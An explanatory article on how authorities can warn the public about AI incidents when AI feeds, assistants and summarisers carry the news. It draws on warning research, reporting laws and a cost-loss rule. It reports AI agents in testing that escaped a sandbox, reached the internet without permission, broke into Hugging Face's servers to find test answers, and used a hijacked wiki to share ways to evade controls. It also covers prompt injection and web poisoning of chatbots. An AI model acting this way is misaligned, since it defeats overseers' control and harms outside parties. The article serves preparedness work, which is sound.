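# Warning the public about an AI incident when AI systems carry the news

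## What a warning about an AI incident is and why its channels matter

A public warning is a message telling people at risk that a threat exists and what to do about it. Governments issue warnings for floods, tornadoes, chemical spills and nuclear accidents, and social scientists have studied how the public responds to them for more than half a century. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's malfunction, misbehaviour or misuse causes harm or a serious threat of harm. Some AI incidents could endanger so many people so quickly that an authority would have to warn the public, as it would about a flood. But much of the public now gets its news through AI systems that rank feeds, summarise search results or phone notifications, or answer questions in a chat window, so the system at fault in an incident may also be the one that carries the news about it.

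There is no known field study of a mass public warning about an AI incident. Researchers have learned about warnings from other hazards, and how far their findings apply to AI incidents depends a good deal on the condition of the channels that carry the warning.

### From detection to action

The sociologists Mileti and Peek (2000), in *The social psychology of public response to warnings*, divide a warning system into three parts: detection, emergency management and public response. In their example, staff at a nuclear power plant notice an abnormal condition, judge whether it threatens anyone outside, and notify a public official. Officials, usually from a city, county or state, then decide whether to warn, by what means, and what people should do, so the link between the plant and its neighbours is indirect. The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), in its definition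 *Early warning system*, lists four elements. It adds knowledge of the risk gathered beforehand and expects warnings to come from "an official source".

To follow a single warning, it helps to divide the process into smaller steps, called the warning chain: detection, decision, message, delivery, checking and action. The alert originator is the body with authority to issue an official public alert. The last step, protective action, is whatever people do to reduce their own exposure to harm, such as leaving, staying indoors or not drinking the water.

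People rarely act on a first alert, so checking is a separate step in the warning chain. The US National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) describes an almost universal gap between receiving an alert and acting on it. People spend part of that gap seeking confirmation from others, which researchers call milling. They do this regardless of the hazard, the technology or the source of the warning. Someone who hears a siren asks a neighbour, turns on the radio or picks up a phone. An AI system can therefore become part of the chain when people check an alert, even if the alert's originator did not use one to deliver it.

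The source of a warning is the person or body it comes from, and the channel is whatever carries it. Mileti and Peek count the source as part of the message, along with the hazard, the location, the timing and the guidance on what to do. In their sample warning, the mayor and the head of civil defence issue the message after conferring with university scientists, the nuclear regulator and the local Red Cross. A radio transmitter passes on that attribution unchanged, but an AI-mediated channel may not. On such a channel, an AI system selects, ranks, summarises or translates messages, or answers questions. When someone asks an assistant about the tap water, it writes a new sentence, perhaps from several pages, and can leave out the name of the health department or the list of affected streets. The reader then has to decide whether to trust the assistant, which has no authority to issue warnings.

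### Why the AI case is unusual

Mileti and Peek point out that the event that causes an emergency sometimes also knocks out telephones, so US federal agencies require nuclear plants to have dedicated lines, radios or alarms for reaching officials. In *When AI becomes an emergency*, the crisis communicator Amanda Coleman warns that when AI starts to fail, emergency broadcast systems and other channels may fail with it. She advises organisations to keep face-to-face and analogue methods ready. In *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, a humanitarian emergency worker asks who speaks to the public when false messages flood their feeds. Both writers are practitioners, and their judgements have not yet been tested.

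Coleman is mainly concerned with channels that stop working. That kind of failure is easy to notice, and an official who gets no dial tone looks for another line. But a faulty AI system that condenses notifications could alter the warning about itself, which a flood cannot do. The altered text would arrive on time, in the usual typeface and under the usual name, so neither the sender nor the reader would have any reason to try another channel.

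The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant gives some idea of what contradictory information can do. According to research that Mileti and Peek review, more than ten times as many people evacuated as officials had advised to leave, and 83% of the evacuees gave confusing and conflicting information as a reason. A garbled warning can lead some people to stay when they should leave, and others to clog the roads when they were safe at home.

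A faulty AI system can disrupt warnings more severely when more channels share it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, describes a small number of models that underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, with billions of users between them. A fault in one model can spread to every application built on it. Someone who checks a news feed against a chatbot may be consulting the same model twice, so a single fault could affect both sources, which is known as a common-cause failure. The same review describes how developers hold information about their systems that outsiders lack, which also makes it harder to warn the public. A county official similarly depends on plant staff to report a leak, but in that case the regulator has required a dedicated means of notification.

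### Most AI incidents need no mass alert

The standard definitions are very broad. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, set out the one used by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. An AI incident is an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm may be to health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to legal rights, or to property, communities or the environment. If the harm is only plausible so far, the OECD's word is "hazard". (A warning does the most good while harm is still on its way, so the working definition of an AI incident given at the start takes in the serious end of the OECD's hazards too.)

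Under a definition like that, most incidents are small. The examples of malfunction in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* include non-existent precedents cited in legal briefs and a reduced fare for bereaved passengers that no airline offered. A judge or a refund can resolve such cases. Mass alerts are suited to incidents near the other end of the OECD's scale, the "AI disaster". techUK's *OECD incident report definitions for AI incidents and related terms* restates the OECD's definition of this as a serious incident that disrupts a community and may exceed its capacity to cope using its own resources.

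Severity alone does not determine whether an incident calls for a public warning. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) applied eight criteria to ten real and structured incidents to see which deserved an international response. Five came out as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". One of the five was psychological harm from conversations with chatbots, where the evidence was OpenAI's estimate that about 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. That is a grave finding, but it is hard to see what an emergency warning would add. Gomez and colleagues call such harms standing conditions, which continue at a low level across a large population with no onset and no end. A warning needs a moment after which people should behave differently. The "discard" label means only that an incident needs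 no international response. One of the three discarded incidents was an alleged ricin plot, which could matter a great deal to the people nearby.

China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025). Later Chinese guidelines for generative AI services define four levels of severity and four phases of response, the second of which is monitoring and early warning. The paper focuses more on prevention, which it compares to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. A public warning is more like a fire escape, since it helps protect people when prevention fails.

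The extreme case is loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as a scenario where at least one general-purpose AI system is running "outside of anyone's control" and getting control back would be "either extremely costly or impossible". It separates such scenarios from today's ordinary malfunctions and notes deep disagreement among experts, some of whom consider human extinction a plausible outcome while others think the whole scenario implausible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires only "no clear path to regaining control", and includes cases where people passively hand control over. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, uses a still looser definition, in which human oversight fails to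 adequately constrain an autonomous system, with potentially catastrophic results. An official using RAND's definition could declare a loss of control over a system that its operator can still easily stop. From here on, "loss of control" has the *International AI Safety Report*'s stricter meaning, which excludes that case.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, finds "weak plausibility" for loss-of-control scenarios but still recommends monitoring the capabilities that would enable them. If one did occur, the response could keep a warning from reaching the public. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes containment measures that rise from isolating a system to shutting down networks and, in the worst class of incident, power supplies, and phones depend on both. An authority can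 also lose its channels to something as ordinary as a software bug in a notification summariser.

### Three situations

The channels that carry a warning about an AI incident can be in any of three conditions, and advice that suits one may be useless or harmful in another.

An AI incident may leave the channels intact. For example, an AI system that controls chemical dosing at a waterworks could fail while feeds, search engines and phones work as usual. Officials can then treat the system much as they would a leaking plant, and the older research on warnings applies most directly in this case. Mileti and Peek conclude that the principles of human response stay constant across hazards as different as floods, tornadoes, explosions and toxic chemicals. The National Academies qualify this a little. In one experiment, people were more willing to pass on dismissive messages about floods than about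 other hazards, so what people already think of a hazard has some effect. Hardly anyone has had to act on a warning about an AI system, so we can only guess how people will first react.

The channels may also work but make ordinary errors. On July 29, 2025, tsunami alerts went out around the Pacific Rim, and within minutes AI-generated videos of giant waves filled social media. Many drew millions of views before moderators and fact-checkers could respond (Beaty, 2025, *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that*). The emergency was a natural one, and the feeds were working normally, spreading what people watched. Chatbots and summarisers also make mistakes. When the BBC tested chatbots on current affairs and found distorted answers, the OECD's incident monitor gathered the press coverage in *Inaccurate AI News Summaries Spark Misinformation Concerns*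 (OECD, 2025). The monitor labelled one article about such testing a hazard, because no actual harm had come to light, and another an incident, because it counted misinformation as harm already done. Such errors are scattered, with different people getting different mistakes, mostly about other subjects, so an official message repeated often enough should reach most people in roughly the right form.

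In the third situation, the channels are compromised, meaning that the AI system on them is faulty, under an outsider's control, or acting against its operator's intent. Errors can then follow a pattern, so that every notice about drinking water may go wrong in the same way. Repeating the notice would only send it through the same fault again.

The line between ordinary error and compromise can be hard to draw. OECD's *AI Chatbots Manipulated to Spread Misinformation via Simple Online Tricks* (2026) describes how researchers showed that planting false pages on the web can lead ChatGPT and Google's chatbots to repeat the falsehoods. Whoever plants the pages can influence some answers without controlling the model. Prompt injection goes further, because instructions hidden in a website can hijack an AI agent and make it act against its user's intentions, as the *International AI Safety Report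 2026* describes.

A practical way to tell whether a channel is compromised or only making ordinary errors is to check whether it can carry a correction. If the alert originator publishes an accurate notice and the operator can show it to users unchanged, the channel is making ordinary errors, however bad its earlier answers were. If nobody can vouch that the correction will reach users unchanged, the safe course is to treat the channel as compromised. A channel can go from either condition to the other within an hour, and in the first hour an authority may well not know which one applies.

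### An example: one model, one city

Suppose a single AI model runs a popular assistant in a city of one million people, ranks the news feed that most residents read, and shortens their phone notifications to a line or two. One morning a water treatment plant fails. The utility sends its customers a notice to boil tap water in every district north of the river, but many phones show a summary saying that the supply is back to normal. The utility's post sits far down the feed, below football news from last week, and the assistant tells residents who ask that the water is safe. The same day, payments stop at two banks. Both tell customers that deposits are safe and that branches will pay out cash, but some customers see a summary about frozen accounts.

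An employee at the utility notices first, because the summary on the employee's phone does not match the notice that went out at eight. By noon, staff comparing phones have listed several dozen alterations, all about water or banking. Nobody knows the cause. A bad update, an intruder and a model acting against its operator's intent would look the same to the city's emergency office.

This is the compromised case. The city's channels would have been intact if the model had only run the pumps at the treatment works, and the errors would have been ordinary if it had garbled one notice in several hundred, regardless of subject. The case is well short of loss of control, because the company that operates the model can still switch it off. But switching it off would take the assistant, the feed ranking and the summaries away from a million people while they are looking for news, and at noon the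 company has not yet accepted that anything is wrong. The phone masts, the local radio transmitter and the city's own staff do not depend on the model.

The emergency office has two threats to warn about, the water and the altered messages. If it warns only about the water, its notice goes through the same summariser as the utility's notice. To warn about the messages, it has to persuade residents to doubt what their phones show them, but most would first check the warning on their phones.

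## Deciding to warn: who knows, who has authority and how much evidence is enough

The emergency office in the example city found out about the altered notices because employees at the utility happened to compare phones. The company that runs the model was better placed to notice, because it has the logs and monitoring alerts and can run the same notice through the summariser again. But it cannot issue an official alert, and the emergency office, which can, cannot see the company's systems. Someone has to pass the information from the company to the authorities, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have set deadlines for doing so.

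### What developers must report, and to whom

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. Developers of the most powerful models have 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The statute counts four things as critical safety incidents:

- theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or tampering with them, that leads to death or injury
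- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the California Legislature's analysis of the bill describes as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the appropriate police or public safety agency within 24 hours. The California State Assembly's analysis of a 2025 draft already describes a 24-hour deadline and an anonymized yearly summary of incidents. Under the final law, Cal OES writes that summary, starting in 2027. Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three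 months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Members of the public can also use the incident reporting channel, according to the law firm Sidley's copy of the text.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), the law sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

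The EU AI Act sets separate reporting duties for models and systems. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice specifies deadlines of two to 15 days. The Act sets similar deadlines for providers of high-risk systems, such as a safety component in a water supply. But the Digital Omnibus, an amendment of July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). Until then, this part of the Act largely does not apply to an AI system that doses chemicals at a European waterworks.

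| Law | Deadline | Recipient | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Cal OES; for 24-hour reports, a suitable police or safety agency | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | In force |
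| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | High-risk duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 |

None of these laws requires anyone to tell the public about an incident while it is happening. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* contrasts this with California's requirement that companies disclose data breaches. EU product rules allow a national authority to order a recall and a public alert, but do not require it to.

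Who receives an incident report matters as much as the deadline for filing it. California's reports go to its Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's response to disasters and can send alerts itself. New York's go to a financial regulator, and the EU's go to the AI Office or a product regulator. None of these sends phone alerts, so they would have to persuade an alert originator to send one.

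### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test measured how well the models could hack, so OpenAI had switched off some of their safeguards. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they got out and went looking for the answers to the test.

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes several earlier signals. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent (a model that acts by itself over many steps) using a makeshift message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious traffic. On-call staff traced it to the hacking test and advised that the run could continue. On July 5, after a shared server had crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it.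 They took the server offline and closed the routes they knew about, and the tests resumed on July 7. Agents were back on the internet the next day, and by July 13 they had administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's systems.

The company had the information, but nobody had put it together. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. The warning process failed within a single organisation, between detection and decision.

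Hugging Face noticed the intrusion independently and went public on July 16, within days. The company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, that it did not know which model was behind it, and that it had told law enforcement. It recommended that users replace their access tokens and check their accounts for recent activity. Hugging Face issued this small public warning, which described a threat and what users could do about it, without knowing who was responsible.

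OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19 another alert led its staff to the agents' activity. On July 20 they found stolen credentials that matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced, and on July 21 OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.

OpenAI therefore took one, 24 or 56 days to go public, depending on whether we count from July 20, June 27 or May 26. A legal deadline that runs from "discovery" also depends on which date counts as discovery. A 15-day deadline would fall on August 4 if counted from July 20, but on July 12 if counted from June 27. On July 12 the agents were still inside Hugging Face's systems, and a report might have stopped them.

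California's deadline did not apply. A Cal OES official told a state hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured, and KQED adds that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. A lawyer might dispute that, because the exclusion covers tests designed to bring out deceptive evasion of controls, and OpenAI had designed this one to bring out hacking. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities. In August the company asked California to go further and require monitoring of models during development, according to Fortune (2026).

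Some people distrusted the announcement. In ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, pointed out that OpenAI needed to raise money and that investors take stories about a model's danger as a sign of its power. A developer that warns the public about its own product can expect such distrust, which is one reason to have an official body issue the warning.

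### The German wiki

The other incident came to light only because outsiders found it. In May and June 2026, OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German programming wiki, and appear to have used it to coordinate with each other. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* that no outsider noticed until late August. Reuters carried the story in early September. Its account, summarised in TechSpot's *OpenAI agents turned an obscure German wiki into a message board* (2026), describes agents sharing answers and ways to evade controls. OpenAI said it was investigating, according to *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum* (Bonifacic, 2026), and then acknowledged the episode after weeks of silence, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026).

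A letter to OpenAI from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) puts the number of posts at nearly 20,000 and cites research suggesting that the company knew about the wiki by June. If so, OpenAI did not disclose it for at least two months. The company's August 26 post, published about a week before the wiki story broke, described agents leaving notes "in some external system" and gave a hypothetical example.

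| Step | Hugging Face break-in | German wiki |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' activity | July 8 to 13, after earlier escapes from May 26 | May and June |
| OpenAI's first knowledge | Partial signals on May 26, June 27 and July 5; connection made on July 20 | Possibly by June |
| Outsiders' first knowledge | Hugging Face, around July 13 | Researchers, late August |
| Report to authorities | Hugging Face by July 16; OpenAI's date unclear | Unclear |
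| Public | July 16 for the attack, July 21 for OpenAI's part | Early September |

The two incidents show the route that information takes, although neither called for a mass alert and a spammed wiki is a nuisance by the standards of emergency management. The route would have been much the same if the agents had reached a water company.

There may be many more such cases. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the company had told the attorney general's office it lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, and had then refused to give details. The suit uses "loss of control" loosely, since OpenAI shut the models down in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed report, paid for an independent one and notified the organisations affected (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). Anthropic, a rival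 developer, has also left questions open. Representative Greg Casar had asked it how often its models had acted outside their authorised environment in the past year and whether it had told any government body. He complains that Anthropic did not address the question (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026).

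### How probable does the harm have to be?

Suppose the information does reach an alert originator. It will be incomplete, and an official will have to decide whether it justifies an alert. Weather forecasters have long used a simple rule for such decisions, called the cost-loss rule. Let p be the probability of harm, C the cost of issuing the warning, and L the loss that the warning would avert if the harm came. The warning costs C whatever happens and saves L with probability p. It is worth issuing when p × L is greater than C, in other words when

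p > C / L

If a warning costs $50 million, mostly in closed businesses and lost working time, and could avert a loss of $2 billion, the rule is to warn once the chance of that loss reaches 50 million divided by 2 billion, or 2.5%. Many people would treat a one-in-forty chance as a reason to keep checking instead.

L is only the part of the loss that the warning prevents, and a warning does nothing for people who never receive it or who read it and carry on as before. If the warning can therefore avert only a sixth of the $2 billion, L drops to about $333 million and the threshold rises to 15%. When a compromised channel keeps the true message from reaching people, the authority must be surer before the warning is worth its cost. Finding a channel that reaches more people lowers the threshold again.

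L also shrinks as time passes, so waiting for better evidence can weaken the case for a warning. Suppose an official puts the probability of harm at 5% at noon, when people could still avert the whole $2 billion loss. That probability is above the 2.5% threshold, so the rule favours an alert, but the official waits for better evidence. By six o'clock the probability has risen to 12%, but only a sixth of the loss is still avertable. The threshold is now 15%, so the rule favours staying silent.

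The rule's weak point is the probability p. Forecasters can check their probabilities against thousands of past storms, but the record of AI incidents is short and, as the wiki shows, incomplete, so any value for p will be somebody's judgement. The rule also works badly when the possible loss L is so large that C / L is practically zero, because a rumour would then justify an alert. Anyone applying the rule to loss of control therefore also needs a minimum standard of evidence, which might be that two teams using different tools have both confirmed the fault.

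In the example city, the probability is easier to estimate than it looks, because staff have already seen several dozen altered notices and some residents are surely drinking the water. Nobody knows the cause, but the formula doesn't include it.

### What false alarms do to the next warning

An authority that warns at a probability of exactly 2.5% will be wrong 39 times out of 40. If false alarms lead people to ignore warnings, the calculation should include that damage. If K is the damage from each false alarm, the threshold becomes (C + K) / (L + K). With K at $100 million, the 2.5% threshold in the example rises to about 7%.

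Nobody has measured K for AI incidents, and studies of tornado warnings disagree about whether the effect is large. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that they killed more people in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States and found that a county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people took protective action. Residents also had little idea what the ratio was, although about three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms and they had plenty of experience of them.

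Deaths are stronger evidence than survey answers, though they also depend on housing, the time of day and other factors that a statistical model can only partly control for. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) partly reconciles the conflicting findings. People who believed that false alarms were common trusted the weather service less and were less inclined to act on its warnings. Believing that the service had missed tornadoes also lowered trust, so an authority that stays silent to protect its credibility can lose credibility that way too.

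How much of this carries over to AI warnings is uncertain. People can see that a storm passed to the north after a false tornado warning, but they may never find out whether an AI system was dangerous, especially if the operator fixed the fault an hour after the warning. Most people have also lived through many tornado or storm warnings but no AI warnings, so if the first one were a false alarm, it would be the only one they had experienced. The false missile alert in Hawaii in 2018 is a poor guide because it came from a mistake during a drill, not from a judgement about weak evidence. K is probably above zero, but probably too small to justify waiting for near-certainty when lives are at stake.

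### The fear of panic

Officials sometimes hold back a warning because they expect the public to panic. In March 2020 President Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward that he had played down the coronavirus because he did not want to create a panic. Clarke and Chess (2008), in *Elites and Panic*, argue that ordinary people seldom panic in disasters and that officials' own fear does more harm, because it leads them to withhold information people need. Drury, Cocking and Reicher (2009), in *The nature of collective resilience*, used accounts from survivors and witnesses of the 2005 London bombings and found that helping was far more common than selfish behaviour, even in smoke-filled underground carriages.

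People sometimes do more than officials ask, as did the evacuees who crowded the roads around Three Mile Island. But they were responding to contradictory information, and clearer warnings would probably have kept more of them at home.

Warnings about money are a harder case, and the findings from floods may not hold for them, because customers who respond by withdrawing their savings can cause a bank to fail, whereas leaving town does not make a river rise. Diamond and Dybvig (1983) showed in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* that each depositor, even without panicking, can have good reason to join a run if the others seem likely to. In the example city, an alert about false messages from banks might therefore start the run that the banks fear. That is a reason to word the alert carefully and talk to the banks and the central bank first, but not to stay silent, because some customers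 are already reading that their accounts are frozen.

### The late alert in Valencia

An authority can lose hours even with good evidence and a working channel, as happened in the floods of October 29, 2024, which killed more than 220 people in the Spanish province of Valencia. Spain's weather agency issued a red warning, its highest, at about 07:30. The University of Valencia had already called off classes. The regional government's emergency committee met at 17:00, and the region sent its alert to mobile phones at 20:11, more than twelve hours after the red warning. By then water had filled streets and ground floors in several towns. The region used the alert to tell people to avoid travelling in the province, but did not tell them to go upstairs.

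The judge investigating the deaths said the alert was late and its content mistaken, and wrote in a ruling that the deaths, unlike the damage to property, could have been avoided. The regional minister responsible for emergencies said in a television interview that she had not known about the phone alert system until that evening, but later retracted the remark.

In terms of the cost-loss rule, p rose all day while L collapsed. Valencia had rain gauges, river gauges, a national forecaster, a clear rule about who could send the alert and a working phone network. An emergency office facing an AI incident may have no gauges, because the nearest equivalents are logs on a company's servers. It is unlikely to decide faster than Valencia did unless the criteria are agreed in advance.

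### What happened when officials practised

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the results of an exercise about such a decision, which RAND ran four times in 2025 with different participants each time. Each run was a two-hour discussion among players acting as the US president's senior national security advisers. In the first half, a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. In the second half, set a week later, the attackers turn out to be AI agents under nobody's control that have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. Their motive is unknown.

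Fifty people took part in the four runs. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and 11 of them were in the same run. Most of the other participants were analysts from RAND and similar organisations.

In the first half, players focused mainly on who was responsible. If China had attacked, players said, this was an act of war, and the United States should move to deter China around Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. Because these responses were incompatible, players in every run wanted a faster way to trace an attack. They also realised that the government alone could see little of an AI system's behaviour and would depend on whoever owned or operated the affected networks.

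Players then looked for measures that made sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. A public warning would also qualify, though Smith and colleagues do not list one. Someone near a driverless car in Los Angeles should keep away from it whether Beijing gave it instructions or nobody did, and Hugging Face told its users to replace their tokens before it knew whose agents had taken them. How a government treats other governments depends on attribution, but advice to the public need not wait for it, provided that whoever issues the advice admits the cause is unknown.

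Players discussed the public in only two of the four runs. In the first half of those runs, they mostly wanted to prevent a panic that would interfere with their preferred response. By the second half, they were asking how people might try to protect themselves, and wanted the government to track how the public saw the threat. They agreed that they needed a messaging plan prepared in advance, but not on what it should ask people to do. Some wanted something like civil defence, with citizens perhaps destroying dangerous machines, while others thought this could wreck equipment needed for the recovery. In only one run, players pointed out that rogue agents would probably have compromised much of the telecommunications network too, and that the government would need another trusted way to communicate.

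The exercise gives some idea of what experienced people think of in the first two hours, and in half of the runs they did not choose to discuss warning the public. It cannot show how the public would behave, because no members of the public took part.

### Emergency powers and triggers

In their work on preparedness, Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Companies' safety frameworks differ on when to escalate, and experts disagree on which warning signs matter most. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments agree on criteria for detection, consider making incident reports mandatory, and protect employees who disclose problems. That protection matters because, as in the Hugging Face case, the first people to see a problem may be a team whose observations never reach the leadership.

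Some governments and lawmakers want powers to act on the AI system directly. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). A bill in the US Congress would require a "kill switch" on advanced AI. Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that the bill has some support from both parties and from industry, but that experts doubt anyone could turn off all AI systems. Copies of open-weight models, which anyone can download, would keep running. Some of RAND's players wanted physical shutdown switches for robots and vehicles because software switches might not work on a compromised machine. Others worried about security and civil rights if many products could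 be switched off remotely.

Curi reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers have also been working through scenarios for the period after a catastrophic AI event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. Many people in the industry told her they expect a major event within six to 12 months. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company runs preparedness exercises and does not treat the scenarios as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment. According to Curi, the planning concentrates on the political reaction, and mainly on educating members of Congress. The companies could also work out whom they would call to have an alert issued and what that person would need to know, but Curi does not mention any such plan.

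Shutdown and warning need different triggers, and most of the proposals deal with shutdown. Turning off a widely used model is expensive and may take away a service that hospitals or banks rely on, so by the cost-loss rule it needs strong evidence. A notice telling residents to boil their water, regardless of what they read in their phone's summary, costs much less and can go out on weaker evidence. If both depend on a single trigger, the notice will be delayed until there is enough evidence for a shutdown.

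There are reasonable objections to fixing any trigger in advance. A numerical threshold can make a guess look precise. Companies may also report less if they know a report could lead to an alert naming their product, and a reporting duty that starts with "discovery" already rewards slow discovery. An official with a checklist may wait to complete it while the situation changes. Judging by Valencia, however, officials using their discretion can be just as slow. A trigger can also permit an alert without forbidding an earlier one.

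The second objection is easier to meet if the trigger for a warning does not depend on the company. An emergency office cannot inspect a model's logs, but it can keep a few dozen ordinary phones, send them its own notices and compare what appears on the screens with what it sent. It could decide beforehand that, say, five altered safety notices confirmed by two members of staff are enough for a warning, whatever the company believes. By that standard, the office in the example city had enough evidence before noon to issue a warning.

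## How people judge a warning and decide to act

Suppose the emergency office in the example city issues its warning at noon and the text reaches a resident unaltered. The resident still has to notice it, understand it, believe it, work out whether it applies to their street and act on it. Research on these steps suggests where a warning about an AI system could fail.

The American researchers Michael Lindell and Ronald Perry developed one of the best-established accounts of how people judge a warning and decide to act. *The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012) sets out a revised version that draws on studies of floods, hurricanes, volcanic eruptions, and chemical and nuclear accidents.

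### From the first sign to a belief

People may learn of a threat by seeing, hearing or smelling it, as with the funnel cloud of a tornado and its roar "like a freight train". Lindell and Perry call such signs environmental cues. People may also notice what others are doing (a social cue), such as a neighbour packing a car, or they may get a warning.

A warning only helps people who receive it, pay attention to it and understand it. In Saragosa, Texas, tornado warnings on an English-language radio station missed residents who routinely listened to Spanish-language stations. Along much of the Oregon coast, mountains block the signal of the government's weather radio. People may also hear the word "millirem" without knowing that it measures radiation. An AI notice that mentioned "model weights" or "agents" would have the same problem.

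People who understand the warning form beliefs about the threat, the action they might take, and the people and organisations involved, whom Lindell and Perry call stakeholders. They judge how likely the threat is and whether it could kill or injure them, damage their property or disrupt their work. They consider whether the action would work and how much money, time, effort and skill it would take. They also judge how much the stakeholders know, whether they can be trusted, and which of them are responsible for protecting the public.

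### Five questions before acting

With these beliefs in mind, people work through five questions, roughly in order. The table applies Lindell and Perry's questions to a flood and to the boil-water notice in the example city.

| Question | In a flood | In the example city |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a real threat? | Heavy rain, a rising river, neighbours leaving | The water looks normal, and the phone summary says the supply is fine |
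| Do I need to protect myself? | The house is beside the river or up the hill | The notice covers districts north of the river, but a summary may leave them out |
| What can I do? | Leave, or go upstairs | Boil water or buy it in bottles; few people know what to do about altered messages |
| Which option is best? | Depends on the roads and the depth of the water | Depends on whether boiling removes the contaminant |
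| Do I need to act now? | The rising water sets a deadline | Nothing visible sets a deadline, though every glass adds to the exposure |

Someone who can't answer one of these questions stops to look for information and faces three more: what do I need to know, where can I find it, and do I need it now? The search usually leads to a different source on a different channel, and people then start again from the first question with whatever they found. Even people who have decided to act may be unable to because they have no car, or may refuse to leave until they have found their children.

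Few people go through every step in order. Lindell and Perry note that an extremely credible or powerful source can get people to leave at once without explaining why. Most sources lack that authority, and the more steps they fail to address in their warnings, the more doubt they leave. People may then keep checking until it is too late to act.

### A threat with nothing to see

Some other hazards, like AI incidents, lack environmental cues. Lindell and Perry point out that ionising radiation and some toxic chemicals give none. Water from a failed treatment plant can also look and taste normal. According to the National Academies, people are more likely to conclude that they should act when something around them confirms the warning. Mileti and Peek observe that people are harder to convince of a flood warning on a sunny day.

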